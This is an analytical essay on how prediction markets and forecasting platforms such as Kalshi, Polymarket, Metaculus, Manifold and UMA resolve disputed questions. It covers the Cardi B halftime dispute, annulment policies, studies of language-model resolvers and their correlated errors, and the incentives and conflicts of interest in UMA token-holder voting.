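When two platforms reach different verdicts on the same event, one may have made a mistake, or they may have asked different questions. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both offered contracts on who would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show, headlined by the singer Bad Bunny. The rapper Cardi B appeared on the field during his set, dancing and apparently mouthing the words. Polymarket ruled that she had performed and paid a dollar for each Yes share, while Kalshi declined to choose and paid 26 cents for Yes and 74 cents for No, according to DeFi Rate's *How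 Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*.

*Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026), published in the newsletter Event Horizon, reproduces both sets of criteria. Kalshi's required the artist to appear on stage or in the official broadcast, to perform, "including dancing, singing, DJ-ing", and to be either a scheduled performer or a guest in another artist's performance. But Kalshi's list of things that were not a performance included "Dancing or appearing on stage without singing/playing instruments", so the criteria conflicted on whether dancing alone counted.

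Polymarket's criteria were much shorter. The contract would resolve to Yes if Cardi B "performs live and in person" during the show and to No otherwise. The main source would be footage of the show. Polymarket later added a note that taking part without singing was enough for a Yes. Some traders complained that the note had appeared only after the show, according to Front Office Sports' *Cardi B Is Cautionary Tale for Prediction Markets* (2026).

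One argument for Yes on Kalshi, which Event Horizon also printed, rests on grammar. The exclusions limit what counts as "a performance", but that noun appears only in the third condition, where it refers to the other artist's set. Bad Bunny clearly gave a performance, so on this reading the exclusions don't apply to Cardi B, and her case depends only on the definition of the verb "performs", which includes dancing. This reading is coherent, but it would make the exclusion of mere dancing almost pointless, and it is hard to believe Kalshi intended that.

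Kalshi's clauses conflicted only if Cardi B did not sing aloud, since both supported Yes if she did. *Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets* (2026) reports that a Kalshi spokesperson told CBS News it was unclear whether she was singing, while Front Office Sports reported that she was dancing and singing. The clairvoyant could have settled whether she sang, but if she only mouthed the words, the clairvoyant would still have had to ask Kalshi which clause took priority.

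So neither company necessarily made a mistake about the show. The two contracts had similar titles but different criteria, and Kalshi's contained a contradiction that Polymarket's did not. Steptoe, a law firm, concludes that a yes-or-no format can hide a good deal of risk about how a contract will be interpreted. One trader complained to the US regulator that Kalshi had paid out $1,300 instead of $5,000.

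Kalshi did not decide whether she performed, so the two platforms did not give opposite answers. It paid out at 26 cents, the last price before it stopped trading. A program that rounded this price to the nearest dollar would record a No that no resolver had given.

Kalshi had clarified the market in a note dated 5 February, three days before the show. The note, which the broker Robinhood displayed on its page *Who will perform at the Big Game?*, deals mainly with people who appear only in advertisements. It restates the conditions about appearing on stage and being a guest, but does not mention dancing or singing, the issue that arose at the show.

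Kalshi has since rewritten its criteria. A copy of its *PERFORM* from May 2026 requires an artist to contribute "actively and perceptibly" by singing, rapping, playing an instrument, DJ-ing or conducting a live band, and no longer lists dancing. The test is now also whether viewers could perceive her singing, which they can judge for themselves, rather than whether she was really singing, which was hard to establish.

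### Precise wording and the question people care about

Each of these disputes suggests a need for tighter criteria. Metaculus advises question writers to leave little room for discretion and not to worry about being too pedantic. But tightening the criteria often changes the question itself.

During a forecasting tournament, Good Judgment's forecasters faced a question about a violent confrontation between China and a neighbour in the South China Sea. Its sponsors wanted to learn about Chinese military aggression. To make the question resolvable, the author counted any fatal encounter between different countries, and the outcome was decided by a Chinese fisherman's stabbing of a South Korean coast guard officer. Anyone who knew the facts could have applied the criteria easily, but the answer gave the sponsors almost no information about Chinese military aggression.

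Metaculus had a similar case with a question about a "Democratic majority" in the US Senate. The criteria required 51 seats. The Democrats won 50 and controlled the chamber through the vice president's casting vote, which most people would call a majority for practical purposes, but the administrators applied the 51-seat requirement. In June 2026, Polymarket also had a contract on whether the Iran deal would be "physically signed" by the end of the month. According to Struct, electronic signatures did not count, and both governments had to sign either the same document or matching ones. This wording avoids disputes over the meaning of "permanent", but makes the outcome depend on whether the deal is signed in ink.

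Metaculus suggests splitting a vague question into several precise ones. For "Will the US decline as a world power?" it proposes asking whether the country will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings, whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency, and whether public debt will rise above 200% of GDP. Together, the answers give a better picture than any one of them. But somebody still has to judge whether they amount to decline, and a country's debt could pass 200% of GDP without the country declining as a power.

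The opposite approach is to keep the wording close to what people care about and let the resolver apply it according to its intent. Accounting standards differ in a similar way. American standards rely on many detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles and the accountant's judgement. Principles work better in cases that nobody foresaw, but rules are more predictable and harder for a self-interested judge to bend. Such bending is a serious worry on a prediction market, where voters may hold shares in the outcome. Loose wording also means that forecasters must partly predict how the resolver will interpret the question.

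A sensible compromise is to follow a question's wording when it is clear and consult the question's purpose when it is not. This works well in a small group with a shared understanding of the question, but less well among thousands of traders with money at stake, because they will disagree about whether the wording is clear. In the Strategy dispute, both sides thought the wording was clear.

### Clarifying the criteria after a market opens

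Platforms can also clarify a question's wording after trading has begun. Mint reports that Polymarket routinely issues clarifications to head off disputes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, found 1,549 clarifications by question creators in Polymarket's blockchain records for 185,550 questions, which means creators clarified fewer than 1% of them.

Nechepurenko then compared the timing of the clarifications with the stages of the oracle process. Before anyone can propose an answer, the market has to request one from UMA's oracle. A reset after a dispute can produce a second request for the same question, so the comparison covers 1,711 pairs of a clarification and a request. In 1,426 (83%) of these pairs, the clarification came after the request and before anyone had proposed an answer.

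The request is a technical step that can come long before the event, so the 83% figure does not show that Polymarket usually changes the rules at the last minute. On the oracle's newer versions, the median wait between a request and the first proposal ranged from about two days to almost nine. The 83% may therefore include harmless corrections made while the event was still in the future, as well as late notes like the one on the Strategy contract. The records do not include when the evidence became public, so they cannot show how many clarifications came after the answer was public.

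### Can anyone foresee a dispute from the criteria?

If bad wording causes disputes, a careful reader should be able to spot the contracts that users will dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang tested whether language models could. They collected the 558 Polymarket events that users had disputed, out of about 140,000, and put nine of them in the instructions as examples, along with three undisputed events. They then gave four models only the rules and timestamps of the other 549 and of 549 randomly chosen undisputed events, and asked each model to predict which ones users had disputed.

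Half of the events were disputed, so guessing would get about 50% right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best with 57%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.1 with 54%, Qwen-Max with 47% and GPT-4o with 40%. Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that the clarity of the wording does not appear to be decisive, and that disputes arise mainly from developments in the world, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation.

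Judging by these scores, the models would be of little use for predicting disputes. Claude flagged about a third of the disputed events and a fifth of the undisputed ones. Outside the test, only roughly 4 events in 1,000 are disputed, so if Claude performed equally well on all of Polymarket, fewer than 1 in 100 of the events it flagged would end in a dispute.

Something in the rules or timestamps was related to disputes, but GPT-4o interpreted it the wrong way. Its accuracy on 1,098 events was 40%, which is very unlikely to be bad luck, since pure guessing would land within about three percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. Reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models. One possible explanation is that long, careful criteria tend to belong to contracts with a lot of money at stake, which people are more likely to dispute. A model that learned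 from thousands of past disputes, instead of twelve examples, might do considerably better.

Disputes are also a poor measure of bad wording. A challenger must post a bond, so a badly worded contract with little money on it may go undisputed. A well-worded contract can be disputed because somebody proposed an answer too early or because a losing trader hoped to win the vote.

Still, Strategy's contracts support the view that the text alone is not enough to predict a dispute. Traders disputed the May contract but not the June one, though nobody could have told them apart by reading the rules. The dispute required both a gap in the criteria and a sale that fell into it. Researchers who want clean labels can therefore catch some bad questions by screening the criteria before a question opens, but others become visible only after the events have happened.

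## Resolution by platform staff, committees and language models

When a question's criteria don't clearly cover what happened, as with Strategy's late filing, the resolver can rule anyway or decline to rule. UMA's voters ruled on the Strategy contract. Metaculus often declines, and has published detailed guidelines on when it will.

A Metaculus administrator can resolve a question as "Ambiguous" or "Annulled" as well as Yes or No. According to Metaculus, "Ambiguous" is for cases where what happened is unclear, because reports conflict or nobody has published the information. "Annulled" is for cases where what happened is clear but the question is not, because events contradicted the author's assumptions or the criteria don't cover them. Both results close the question without scoring anyone.

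Metaculus justifies this mainly on grounds of fairness. Suppose two people read the criteria carefully and interpret them differently but reasonably, so one forecasts 90% and the other 10%. Whichever way the administrators rule, one of them gets a Brier score of 0.81 without having misjudged anything about the world.

### Ambiguous and Annulled in practice

One of Metaculus's examples is a question on whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The question was about the first such feature, but the author didn't know that Facebook had already introduced one before the question opened. The administrators resolved it as Ambiguous. Under the current definitions it looks more like an Annulled question, since nobody doubted that the feature existed.

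Metaculus contrasts this with a hypothetical question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. That has happened before too, but every reader knows about the 1945 bombings and understands that the question is about a new one. A false assumption is harmless if all forecasters correct it in the same way.

Metaculus introduced the Annulled category in April 2023. Earlier questions are marked Ambiguous whether the question was flawed or the outcome was unclear. One example is *What will the Federal Reserves' Industrial Production Index be for November 2021* (2021), which concerned semiconductors and related products. The Federal Reserve publishes such figures every month, so the question was presumably flawed. Counting the older Ambiguous results therefore doesn't show how often the outcome itself was unclear.

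Metaculus' question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* had 760 forecasters, who collectively gave it a 25% chance, and it resolved as Ambiguous. In May 2022, Metaculus (2022) opened a second question on whether the first would resolve ambiguously. Its 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%, and it resolved Yes. They were predicting the administrators' decision, and even someone who knew exactly where Russian troops had been could have been unsure how the administrators would treat the reports.

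Some annulments happen even though nothing went wrong. Metaculus lets people forecast conditional questions in pairs, such as whether it will rain tomorrow if it rains today, and whether it will rain tomorrow if it doesn't. If it rains today, the platform automatically annuls the second question and later scores the first. One question in every pair is annulled this way, so an annulment rate that includes conditional questions would overstate how often questions go wrong.

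Metaculus also annuls questions that have no clear way to resolve to one of the answers. For example, a question on whether a painting is a forgery might resolve Yes if a laboratory proves that it is, while nothing would count as proof that it is genuine. The question would then realistically either resolve Yes or be annulled. If q is the chance of a Yes and p is the forecast, the expected Brier score is q(1 − p)², because an annulled question adds nothing. The best forecast is therefore 100%, however unlikely a forgery is. Keeping such questions in the scoring would reward people for ignoring what they believe.

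Choosing between No and annulment can be difficult. Metaculus' *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022), about China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735, resolved as Ambiguous in November 2022, when investigators had not published a cause. Going by the title alone, the answer seems to be No, since nobody had identified a technical problem. But a No would have suggested to many readers that the aircraft was sound, which nobody had established.

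### Changing a verdict

Metaculus has no separate body for appeals. A forecaster who thinks a resolution is wrong tags the administrators in a comment, who decide whether to change the resolution. They require stronger evidence for a complaint about unclear criteria if nobody raised the problem while the question was open, and they apply the same standard to claims that a question resolved incorrectly. This favours people who read the criteria early and makes it harder for someone who has just received a bad score to use a loophole.

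Metaculus normally changes a resolution only if it was wrong given the information available at the time, but some questions also allow a change if later results differ. An election question, for example, might resolve on the first projections and re-resolve if the final count disagrees. Without such a clause, a No that was reasonable when the administrators entered it may well stand even if it emerges years later that the event had secretly happened. Anyone who copies resolutions into a dataset should recheck them from time to time, since the platform may have corrected some.

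The rule about written criteria leaves Metaculus administrators some freedom over sources. Metaculus distinguishes questions about what a source publishes, such as how many votes the Electoral College gives a candidate, from questions about the world that use a source as an acceptable approximation, such as how many people died of COVID-19 according to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. It admits that a question author's intention is often unclear. Unless the question rules it out, administrators will try to replace a source they judge defunct, obsolete or inadequate with an equivalent one.

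If Metaculus had hosted the question about the Department of Government Efficiency's contract cuts, its administrators might have judged the inflated tracker inadequate and looked for a better source. They might equally have decided that the question was about the tracker's figure. In either case, a dataset would show only Yes or No, and its user would not know whether the label described the actual cuts or the tracker's figure.

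Administrators can also clarify an open question, but they consider whether this would harm people who have already forecast. Clarifying is most appropriate when the question is new, when its criteria conflict, or when the clarification fills a gap without changing the meaning much. Otherwise, administrators often have to annul the question. This policy is meant to prevent the kind of harm caused by Polymarket's note on the Strategy contract, which came after the event and moved the price by nearly 80 cents.

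### Panels of experts

Some forecasting questions are interesting because they need judgment, such as how much a programmer can shape a learning system's rewards before it no longer learns "from first principles", or how impressive a year's progress in some field was. There are no official statistics that settle these questions, and tighter wording would probably turn them into different ones.

The AI Forecasting Resolution Council was an attempt to make such questions usable. Its organisers, a group called Parallel Forecast, planned for at least five AI experts, and possibly more than twenty later, whose rulings any forecasting project could use. Projects requested rulings through a form, and the organisers promised to say within a week whether the council could take the request and when it could rule. They also kept a public database of verdicts and pending requests.

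Verdicts on the two example questions would mean different things. Some systems would clearly count as learning from first principles and others clearly would not, so experts can apply the phrase well or badly, and the panel's job is to judge the cases in between. But "How impressive was progress?" is closer to a question about what the panel thinks. A forecaster can do well on it by knowing the panel's tastes, and its answer is most naturally labeled as a statement about the panel.

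Metaculus has Resolution Councils, each an individual or group named in a particular question's criteria. It uses them for questions it thinks could be in the top 1% on the platform for impact, and says its aim is to avoid ambiguous resolutions. Council members must choose the resolution that best fits the question and its criteria, so in Hart's terms they are scorers applying a rule.

A council lets more questions resolve Yes or No instead of being annulled, which helps forecasters who want a score. It also produces more labels, but the added labels come from questions where the facts or the wording were unclear, so they depend most on who was on the council.

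### Refunds, last prices and review committees

On Manifold, question creators can't routinely consult a staff of administrators, and much depends on how carefully they wrote the question. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* argued that the average Manifold question is far too vague, but that many people would not ask questions at all if they had to be as precise as question writers on Metaculus. The commenter also said that Metaculus resolutions sometimes differ from a fairly clear ordinary answer because of what most people would call a technicality.

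Manifold's equivalent of annulment, called N/A, cancels the trades and returns what people staked. Refunds are possible because the money was mostly play money held by one company. Unlike Metaculus's approach, N/A also takes back the profits of traders who had already sold.

Kalshi's own staff resolve contested contracts. Tarun Kota's *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* describes an operations team that checks each outcome against the source named in advance and an Outcome Review Committee that handles ambiguous cases. Because Kalshi is a regulated exchange, it is clear who is accountable for a ruling. But traders have to trust a single company, and Kota doubts that the method could serve thousands of simultaneous markets.

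The dispute over Cardi B's halftime appearance shows why that trust matters. Kalshi wrote the contradictory criteria and also applied them. The trader who objected to its payout of 26 cents per Yes share complained to the regulator.

Platforms record the same kind of failure differently. Metaculus leaves the question without a score, Manifold cancels the market, Kalshi records a price of 26 cents, and Polymarket records an even split when its oracle reports that the answer is unknown. A researcher who merges their data has to convert all of these to "no label". Otherwise, a program that expects a number between 0 and 1 might treat the last two as probabilities.

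### Language models as resolvers

Because staff time is limited, Metaculus rejects most proposed questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough. This makes automatic resolution attractive, but for now people still resolve the questions. Metaculus (2023) asked its forecasters when AI would start to resolve binary questions on the platform. The question for 2025 resolved No, and the combined forecast of 60 forecasters for 2030 was 70%.

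Bosse and colleagues used language model agents to resolve the 1,499 questions they had generated. The three Gemini 3 Pro agents, one with a different prompt, disagreed on 131 questions (8.7%). An Opus 4.5 agent settled these disagreements and agreed with the Gemini majority 74% of the time. In total, 436 questions resolved Yes, 1,058 resolved No and 5 were annulled.

An expert checked 100 of the questions, chosen at random, and needed an average of 13 minutes for each, even with help from AI tools. At that pace, checking the full set would take about 325 hours. The expert found four errors. One Yes should have been No, one No should have been Yes, and two questions resolved Yes or No should have been annulled.

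The expert annulled three questions, and the automated system had identified one of them. In each case, the data that the criteria relied on was unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one question, and the sources that the criteria allowed for the other two did not publish the figure.

From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that 4.9% of the system's resolutions are wrong and that 3.9% of its questions need annulment. Their method amounts to adding two imaginary questions to the sample, one that failed and one that did not, so 3 out of 100 becomes 4 out of 102. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few cases, and the 95% interval for the annulment rate runs from 1.1% to 8.4%.

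### Is a 4% annulment rate better than 8%?

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their system produces clear questions more often than a leading platform with human authors. The evidence for this is weak because their interval includes 8% and the two sets of questions are very different. Their questions had to resolve within eleven weeks, which left little time for a source to close or an assumption to fail, while some Metaculus questions stay open for decades.

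They also discarded nearly nine-tenths of the questions they drafted. AI agents rated each draft for quality, ambiguity and whether another AI agent could resolve it, and only questions with the top rating on all three were kept. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means that the 4.9% error rate applies to questions that a model had already judged easy for a model to resolve. The rate on an ordinary set of questions from Metaculus or Polymarket could be much higher.

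Outside forecasters who reviewed 149 of the surviving questions thought that 12 of them (8.1%) were ambiguous or flawed and unlikely to resolve properly, which is more than the 3 in 100 that eventually had to be annulled. The samples are too small to draw much from the difference, but it would be expected if some flaws matter only when events unfold in a particular way.

An annulment rate also depends on who resolves the questions. Metaculus staff annul a question when careful readers could reasonably have understood it in different ways. A resolver who always picked the more likely reading would annul far fewer of the same questions, even though they were no better written.

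### Why the agents rarely annul

Bosse and colleagues saw the same tendency to annul too rarely in their own system, which annulled 5 of 1,499 questions. If 3.9% needed annulment, it should have annulled about 58, or about 16 at the bottom of the interval, 1.1%. The sample of 100 happened to include one of the five annulled questions, so the one in three that the system caught there probably overstates its catch rate across all the questions.

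The three Gemini agents would not have annulled any questions by themselves. All five annulments came from Opus 4.5, which saw only the 131 questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed. If all three accepted the same unsuitable source, the question never reached Opus 4.5.

Bosse and colleagues attribute the problem to Gemini 3 Pro's tendency to accept extracts in Google's search results without checking whether the criteria allow the source. One question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road safety programme on its website between 15 October and 31 December. Gemini resolved it using the "last updated" date on the current page, which fell inside that period but doesn't show when each award was listed. Depending on the prompt, Opus 4.5 either concluded that it could not verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the relevant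 weeks.

The prompt may have discouraged agents from annulling questions. The version that Bosse and colleagues publish, which they used with slight modifications, instructs the agent to resolve the question "to YES or NO" and to record the result as true or false. Annulment appears only in the instructions for two other fields, once as something a losing bettor might push for and once as a possible weakness to report. The agent must also read the criteria extremely literally and write a justification that would convince someone who had just lost money on the question. An agent that follows these instructions will look for the best argument for YES or NO. Opus 4.5 still annulled some questions, so the choice of model also matters.

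Questions about obscure events are also difficult to resolve, because a No often rests on finding no evidence that the event happened. A US attack on Greenland, which Bosse and colleagues asked about, would have been widely reported. But they also asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The agents could not easily search the list, found no news reports and got the answer wrong. The two wrong Yes-or-No answers in the checked sample went in opposite directions, so the sample doesn't show that the system leans towards No overall.

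### Three models and a vote

Kota tested whether several different models would resolve questions better than one. The test used 1,189 yes-or-no questions from KalshiBench, a collection of Kalshi markets. All of the questions closed after April 2025. For each question, a search engine retrieved up to ten sources published no later than a day after the market's resolution date. DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model then received the same sources. Kota identifies the OpenAI model as GPT-5 Nano in the method and as GPT-4o in the results. Each model returned Yes or No with a confidence between 0 and 1, and could not answer that the evidence was insufficient.

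"Accuracy" in this study means agreement with the verdict that Kalshi recorded, so a model that was right where Kalshi was wrong would be marked wrong. The three models individually agreed with Kalshi on 81.2% to 82.4% of questions. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by confidence reached 83.4%. Kota calls the gain over the best single model significant, but it amounts to 12 questions, and the statistical tests in the thesis compare the voting methods only with each other.

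If the three models made their mistakes independently, voting would help far more. With each right 82% of the time, the chance that at least two are right is

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 ≈ 0.91

The vote fell well short of 91% because the models tended to fail on the same questions. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. All three gave the same wrong answer on about 114 questions, compared with about seven if their errors had been independent. Those 114 questions account for more than half of the majority vote's mistakes.

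Some of this overlap came from the shared evidence. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in a certain season of *Saturday Night Live*. None of the ten sources mentioned him, so all three models answered No, while Kalshi had ruled Yes. On another question, the models had relevant evidence and interpreted it the same way. Kalshi had ruled that a budget law cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. The models noticed that the sources implied cuts of about $825 billion, but all three answered No because no source stated that the bill had become law.

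The same dependence on search results probably explains much of the variation between subjects. The weighted vote agreed with Kalshi on 92.9% of sports questions but only 66.1% of cryptocurrency questions. The price of bitcoin at a given minute is unambiguous but hard to find in news articles, and Kota suggests looking it up directly from a price service. Chainlink Labs, which builds oracles, had an earlier system resolve 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket questions. According to Kota, the system matched Polymarket's verdicts on 99.7% of sports questions and 84.3% of politics questions.

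Kota also let each model read the anonymous reasoning of the other two and change its answer. Agreement with Kalshi fell to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident but mistaken models leading others to abandon correct answers. The counts of changed answers don't support this. Of the 88 changes across all three models, 45 replaced a right answer with a wrong one and 43 did the reverse. That is a net loss of two right answers, while the vote matched Kalshi on about 80 fewer questions.

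Calculated from the counts, each model's accuracy was only about 75% or 76% before it saw the other models' reasoning. Something other than the discussion must have lowered the scores, perhaps the different prompts Kota used for this version. The study therefore shows little about whether discussion between models helps or harms resolution.

Disagreement between independent models was a useful warning sign. On the 47% of questions where all three models agreed and their average confidence was above the median of 0.91, they matched Kalshi 97.9% of the time. Where they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. Kota proposes that a market should settle the first group automatically and send the rest to people.

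The gap between these results and the 95% of Bosse and colleagues doesn't mean that one system is that much better, because their agents could search the web freely months later, their questions were chosen to be easy to resolve, and a careful person checked the answers. Both studies used models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### When the resolver resembles the model under test

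Shared mistakes matter more when researchers use verdicts as labels to choose among a model's features. For example, a researcher studying Llama might have two candidate features, one that tracks whether a statement is true and one that tracks what Llama would conclude from the evidence. To save money, the researcher might use DeepSeek's verdicts as labels.

Kota's figures give a rough idea of what could happen, if Kalshi's verdicts are treated as the truth. DeepSeek was right on 980 of the 1,189 questions, so a perfect truth feature would match 82% of its labels. Llama's answers would match about 1,079 labels, or 91%, because both models got about 918 questions right and another 161 wrong. The researcher would therefore choose the feature that reproduces Llama's answers over the perfect truth feature.

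This calculation uses the models' answers, not measurements of features, and it exaggerates the danger for forecasting questions. In Kota's study, both models read the same ten sources. In the forecasting proposal, the researcher records each feature before the event, when the model under test has no evidence to misread. A feature recorded months earlier can hardly predict that a resolver will err because its search missed an article. Such errors act mostly as noise, which lowers both candidates' match with the labels.

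Errors of interpretation are different because they can follow from the question's text. A resolver model that requires explicit confirmation will tend to answer No to questions about events that few people report. If the model under test has the same tendency, one of its features could predict those mistaken labels in advance. A shared preference for reading loose words literally could have the same effect. Models trained on similar text probably share some of these tendencies, and a resolver that is a copy of the model under test presumably shares nearly all of them.

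Using a resolver from a different developer should reduce the overlap in errors without removing it. In Kota's data, the errors of DeepSeek and Llama had a correlation of 0.69, and the OpenAI model's correlations with them were 0.58 and 0.53. A correlation of 1 would mean that two models failed on exactly the same questions. Keeping only the labels on which several models agree removes many errors, but those models share the errors that remain. Among the 563 questions that Kota would settle automatically, about 12 verdicts were wrong, and all three models had agreed on each with high confidence.

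## Disputes decided by a vote of token holders

Polymarket writes its own criteria and sometimes clarifies them, but it lets holders of the UMA token, a cryptocurrency that anyone can buy, decide most disputed answers. In its early years, its own staff decided them. According to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint, Polymarket handed the task to UMA in early 2022, when it settled with the US derivatives regulator. Relying on outside voters supported Polymarket's argument that it was an offshore platform not subject to US rules.

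Voting on outcomes predates UMA. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, describe Truthcoin, a 2014 design in which participants vote on what happened and are penalised for voting badly. UMA also penalises voters, but its token holders vote only when somebody disputes an answer.

### From proposal to vote

Whoever proposes an answer posts a bond, typically $750, and others have two hours to dispute the answer by posting the same amount. If nobody does, the proposer gets the bond back with a small reward, which is $2 according to PolymarketGuide's *UMA Oracle*. A proposer whose answer is wrong or too early loses the bond.

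According to Polymarket's documentation, a first dispute resets the question, and someone has to propose an answer again. Nechepurenko found that the median wait for this second proposal was between about 5 and 48 minutes, depending on the version of the oracle. The second proposal stands unless somebody disputes it, in which case voters debate the evidence on Discord for a day or two and then vote. A disputed question takes four to six days in all.

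The documentation also says that anyone can propose an answer, but this may be out of date. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* describes a change that lets only approved addresses propose answers, though anyone can still dispute them. Inexperienced users had been proposing answers too soon, which cost them their bonds and delayed markets by up to four days. Catenaa's *UMA to Limit Polymarket Resolution Proposals to Whitelisted Users to Reduce Disputes* (2025) puts the number of approved addresses at 37.

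To vote, holders must stake their tokens by locking them up with UMA. Each staked token counts as one vote. PolymarketGuide's *Voting* explains that voters have 24 hours to submit an encrypted vote, which they can change as often as they like, and another 24 hours to reveal it. UMA's *DVM 2.0* requires at least 5 million tokens to take part and 65% of all staked tokens to back the same answer. Otherwise the question goes to another round, and after four such failures UMA can delete it.

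Voters choose between "Yes", "No", "unknown" and "too early". On Polymarket, "unknown" pays both sides equally. "Too early" means the voters think the criteria did not yet allow an answer, so it pays nobody and reopens the question for another proposal.

UMA can reject a correct proposal because it came too early. In July 2025, Denny Hamlin crossed the line first in a NASCAR race at 6:58 p.m., and one minute later a trader proposed answers for all 40 drivers' contracts, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. Hamlin won, but UMA rejected the proposals because NASCAR had not yet finished its post-race inspection.

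Some UMA votes on Polymarket questions do not settle the market, which affects how to count votes. OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of new software linking Polymarket to UMA, explains that a first disputed proposal also goes to UMA's voters, but the market ignores the result and follows the replacement proposal. The vote on the first proposal presumably decides only who keeps the bonds. The audit adds that the older software worked the same way, and that nothing in the software limits how long a question can stay open if the answer keeps coming back as too early.

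### What a voter gains by joining the majority

Everyone who stakes tokens earns a share of a fixed reward, however they vote. The reward is currently 0.18 tokens a second across all stakers, according to UMA's *Voting Walkthrough*. A voter who misses a vote or votes outside the majority loses 0.1% of their stake, and the voters in the majority share the proceeds. UMA describes this as a penalty for voting wrongly, which in practice means voting for the losing answer, because its software has no separate record of the facts.

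Suppose that a voter has staked 10,000 tokens, so that each losing vote costs 10 tokens. She has studied the evidence and is certain that the answer is No, but she thinks there is a 70% chance that the majority will vote Yes. Leaving aside the bonus for winning, her expected losses are:

Voting No: 0.7 × 10 = 7 tokens

Voting Yes: 0.3 × 10 = 3 tokens

Suppose a token holder loses 10 tokens if she votes with the minority. If p is the chance of a Yes majority, she loses (1 − p) × 10 tokens on average by voting Yes and p × 10 by voting No. So she does better by voting Yes whenever p is above one half, however certain she is about the facts.

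The bonus can shift this threshold only a little. Since 65% of staked tokens must agree, the losers and absentees hold at most 35%, and our voter's bonus cannot exceed 10 × 35/65, or about 5.4 tokens. Even if a Yes majority brought no bonus and a No majority brought the largest one, voting Yes would have a higher expected payoff than voting No once p passed about 61%.

*Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) gives a token price of 51 cents in May 2026. At that price, our voter risks about $5 per question on a stake worth $5,100, so a voter who cares about getting the answer right can easily afford to be in the minority now and then.

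The 0.1% penalty for missing or losing a vote adds up. Devor counted 354 UMA votes connected with Polymarket in March 2026, more than triple the number a year earlier. Someone who missed or lost all of them would have given up about 30% of their stake in one month. UMA originally set the penalty based on how often votes took place before 2023, so that someone who never voted would roughly break even after the staking reward. With hundreds of votes a month, abstaining is expensive, so holders have a reason to vote on questions they have not studied, and the easiest way to do that is to guess what the majority will choose.

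### When the truth is the easiest answer to agree on

UMA replies that voters who want to match the majority will usually vote for the truth. The argument comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station because they expected others to think of it too. Such an answer is now called a Schelling point. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* applies the idea to voting, claiming that "the most likely consensus of non-colluding participants is the truth".

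This argument is convincing when the question is clear. In the invented airport contract, each voter would expect the others to look up the weather service's reading and vote Yes. Voters would need some way to coordinate on a false answer, because the true one is already on the website. The prospect of a vote also discourages people from proposing false answers, since they would expect to lose $750. Clear questions therefore seldom reach the voters, which may be the vote's most useful effect.

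The questions that do reach voters are more often ones where the truth is hard to establish or the criteria are unclear. Voters then need something else to agree on, such as an earlier ruling on a similar question (as with Zelenskyy's suit), a clarification from Polymarket, the declared vote of a large holder, or the market price. Trading continues during the vote, so anyone can see which answer traders expect to win. But a voter who follows the price relies on traders who may be trying to predict the vote.

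UMA encrypts ballots to stop voters from copying each other. Asianet Newsable's *How UMA Turns Game Theory Into Data Integrity* relays UMA's claim that secrecy also prevents bribery, because nobody can check how a bribed voter has voted. Encryption does hide the running total, but each vote becomes public in the second phase, so a briber could pay afterwards. Voters can also still announce their intentions on Discord.

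One market from March 2026 shows how much such announcements can matter. Polymarket asked whether President Trump would talk to China's President Xi Jinping that month, and people traded about $12 million on it. When reporters asked Trump whether he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, he said, "I have." Chinese state media, which often report calls between the two leaders, never confirmed one.

On the evening of 29 March, the price of Yes peaked at 96.5 cents. Devor found no news to explain the rise. It seems to have happened because a voter with about 10% of the vote had announced support for Yes on Discord. Polymarket then announced that there was no "consensus of credible reporting" that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched sides, the price fell sharply, and the market resolved No.

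Neither announcement changed whether Trump and Xi spoke in March. Some voters may have switched because they expected the others to follow Polymarket. Others may have thought the clarification was a fair reading of the criteria, and Polymarket does ask voters to take clarifications into account. UMA's voting app has displayed clarifications beside the question since May 2025. The votes look the same either way. The ruling may have been a sensible application of the criteria even if the call took place.

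### Who votes, and what they have at stake

The Journal found that in most disputes the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. One service, UMA.rocks, lets holders pool their tokens and has a committee decide how to vote. It accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes, and some traders watch it for signs of how the rest of the vote will go.

Many voters also trade on Polymarket, and no rule prevents them from voting on markets in which they hold shares. The Journal linked at least 60% of the past year's active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five.

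Devor found a much higher share. In 36 (72%) of 50 randomly sampled Polymarket questions that UMA's voters had decided over four months, some of the voters had bets on the answer. The sample is small, but allowing for sampling error, the true share would still be between about 58% and 83%, well above one in five. The two analyses covered different periods and probably linked voters to accounts in different ways. The Journal's share was also of all disputes, some of which may never have reached a binding vote.

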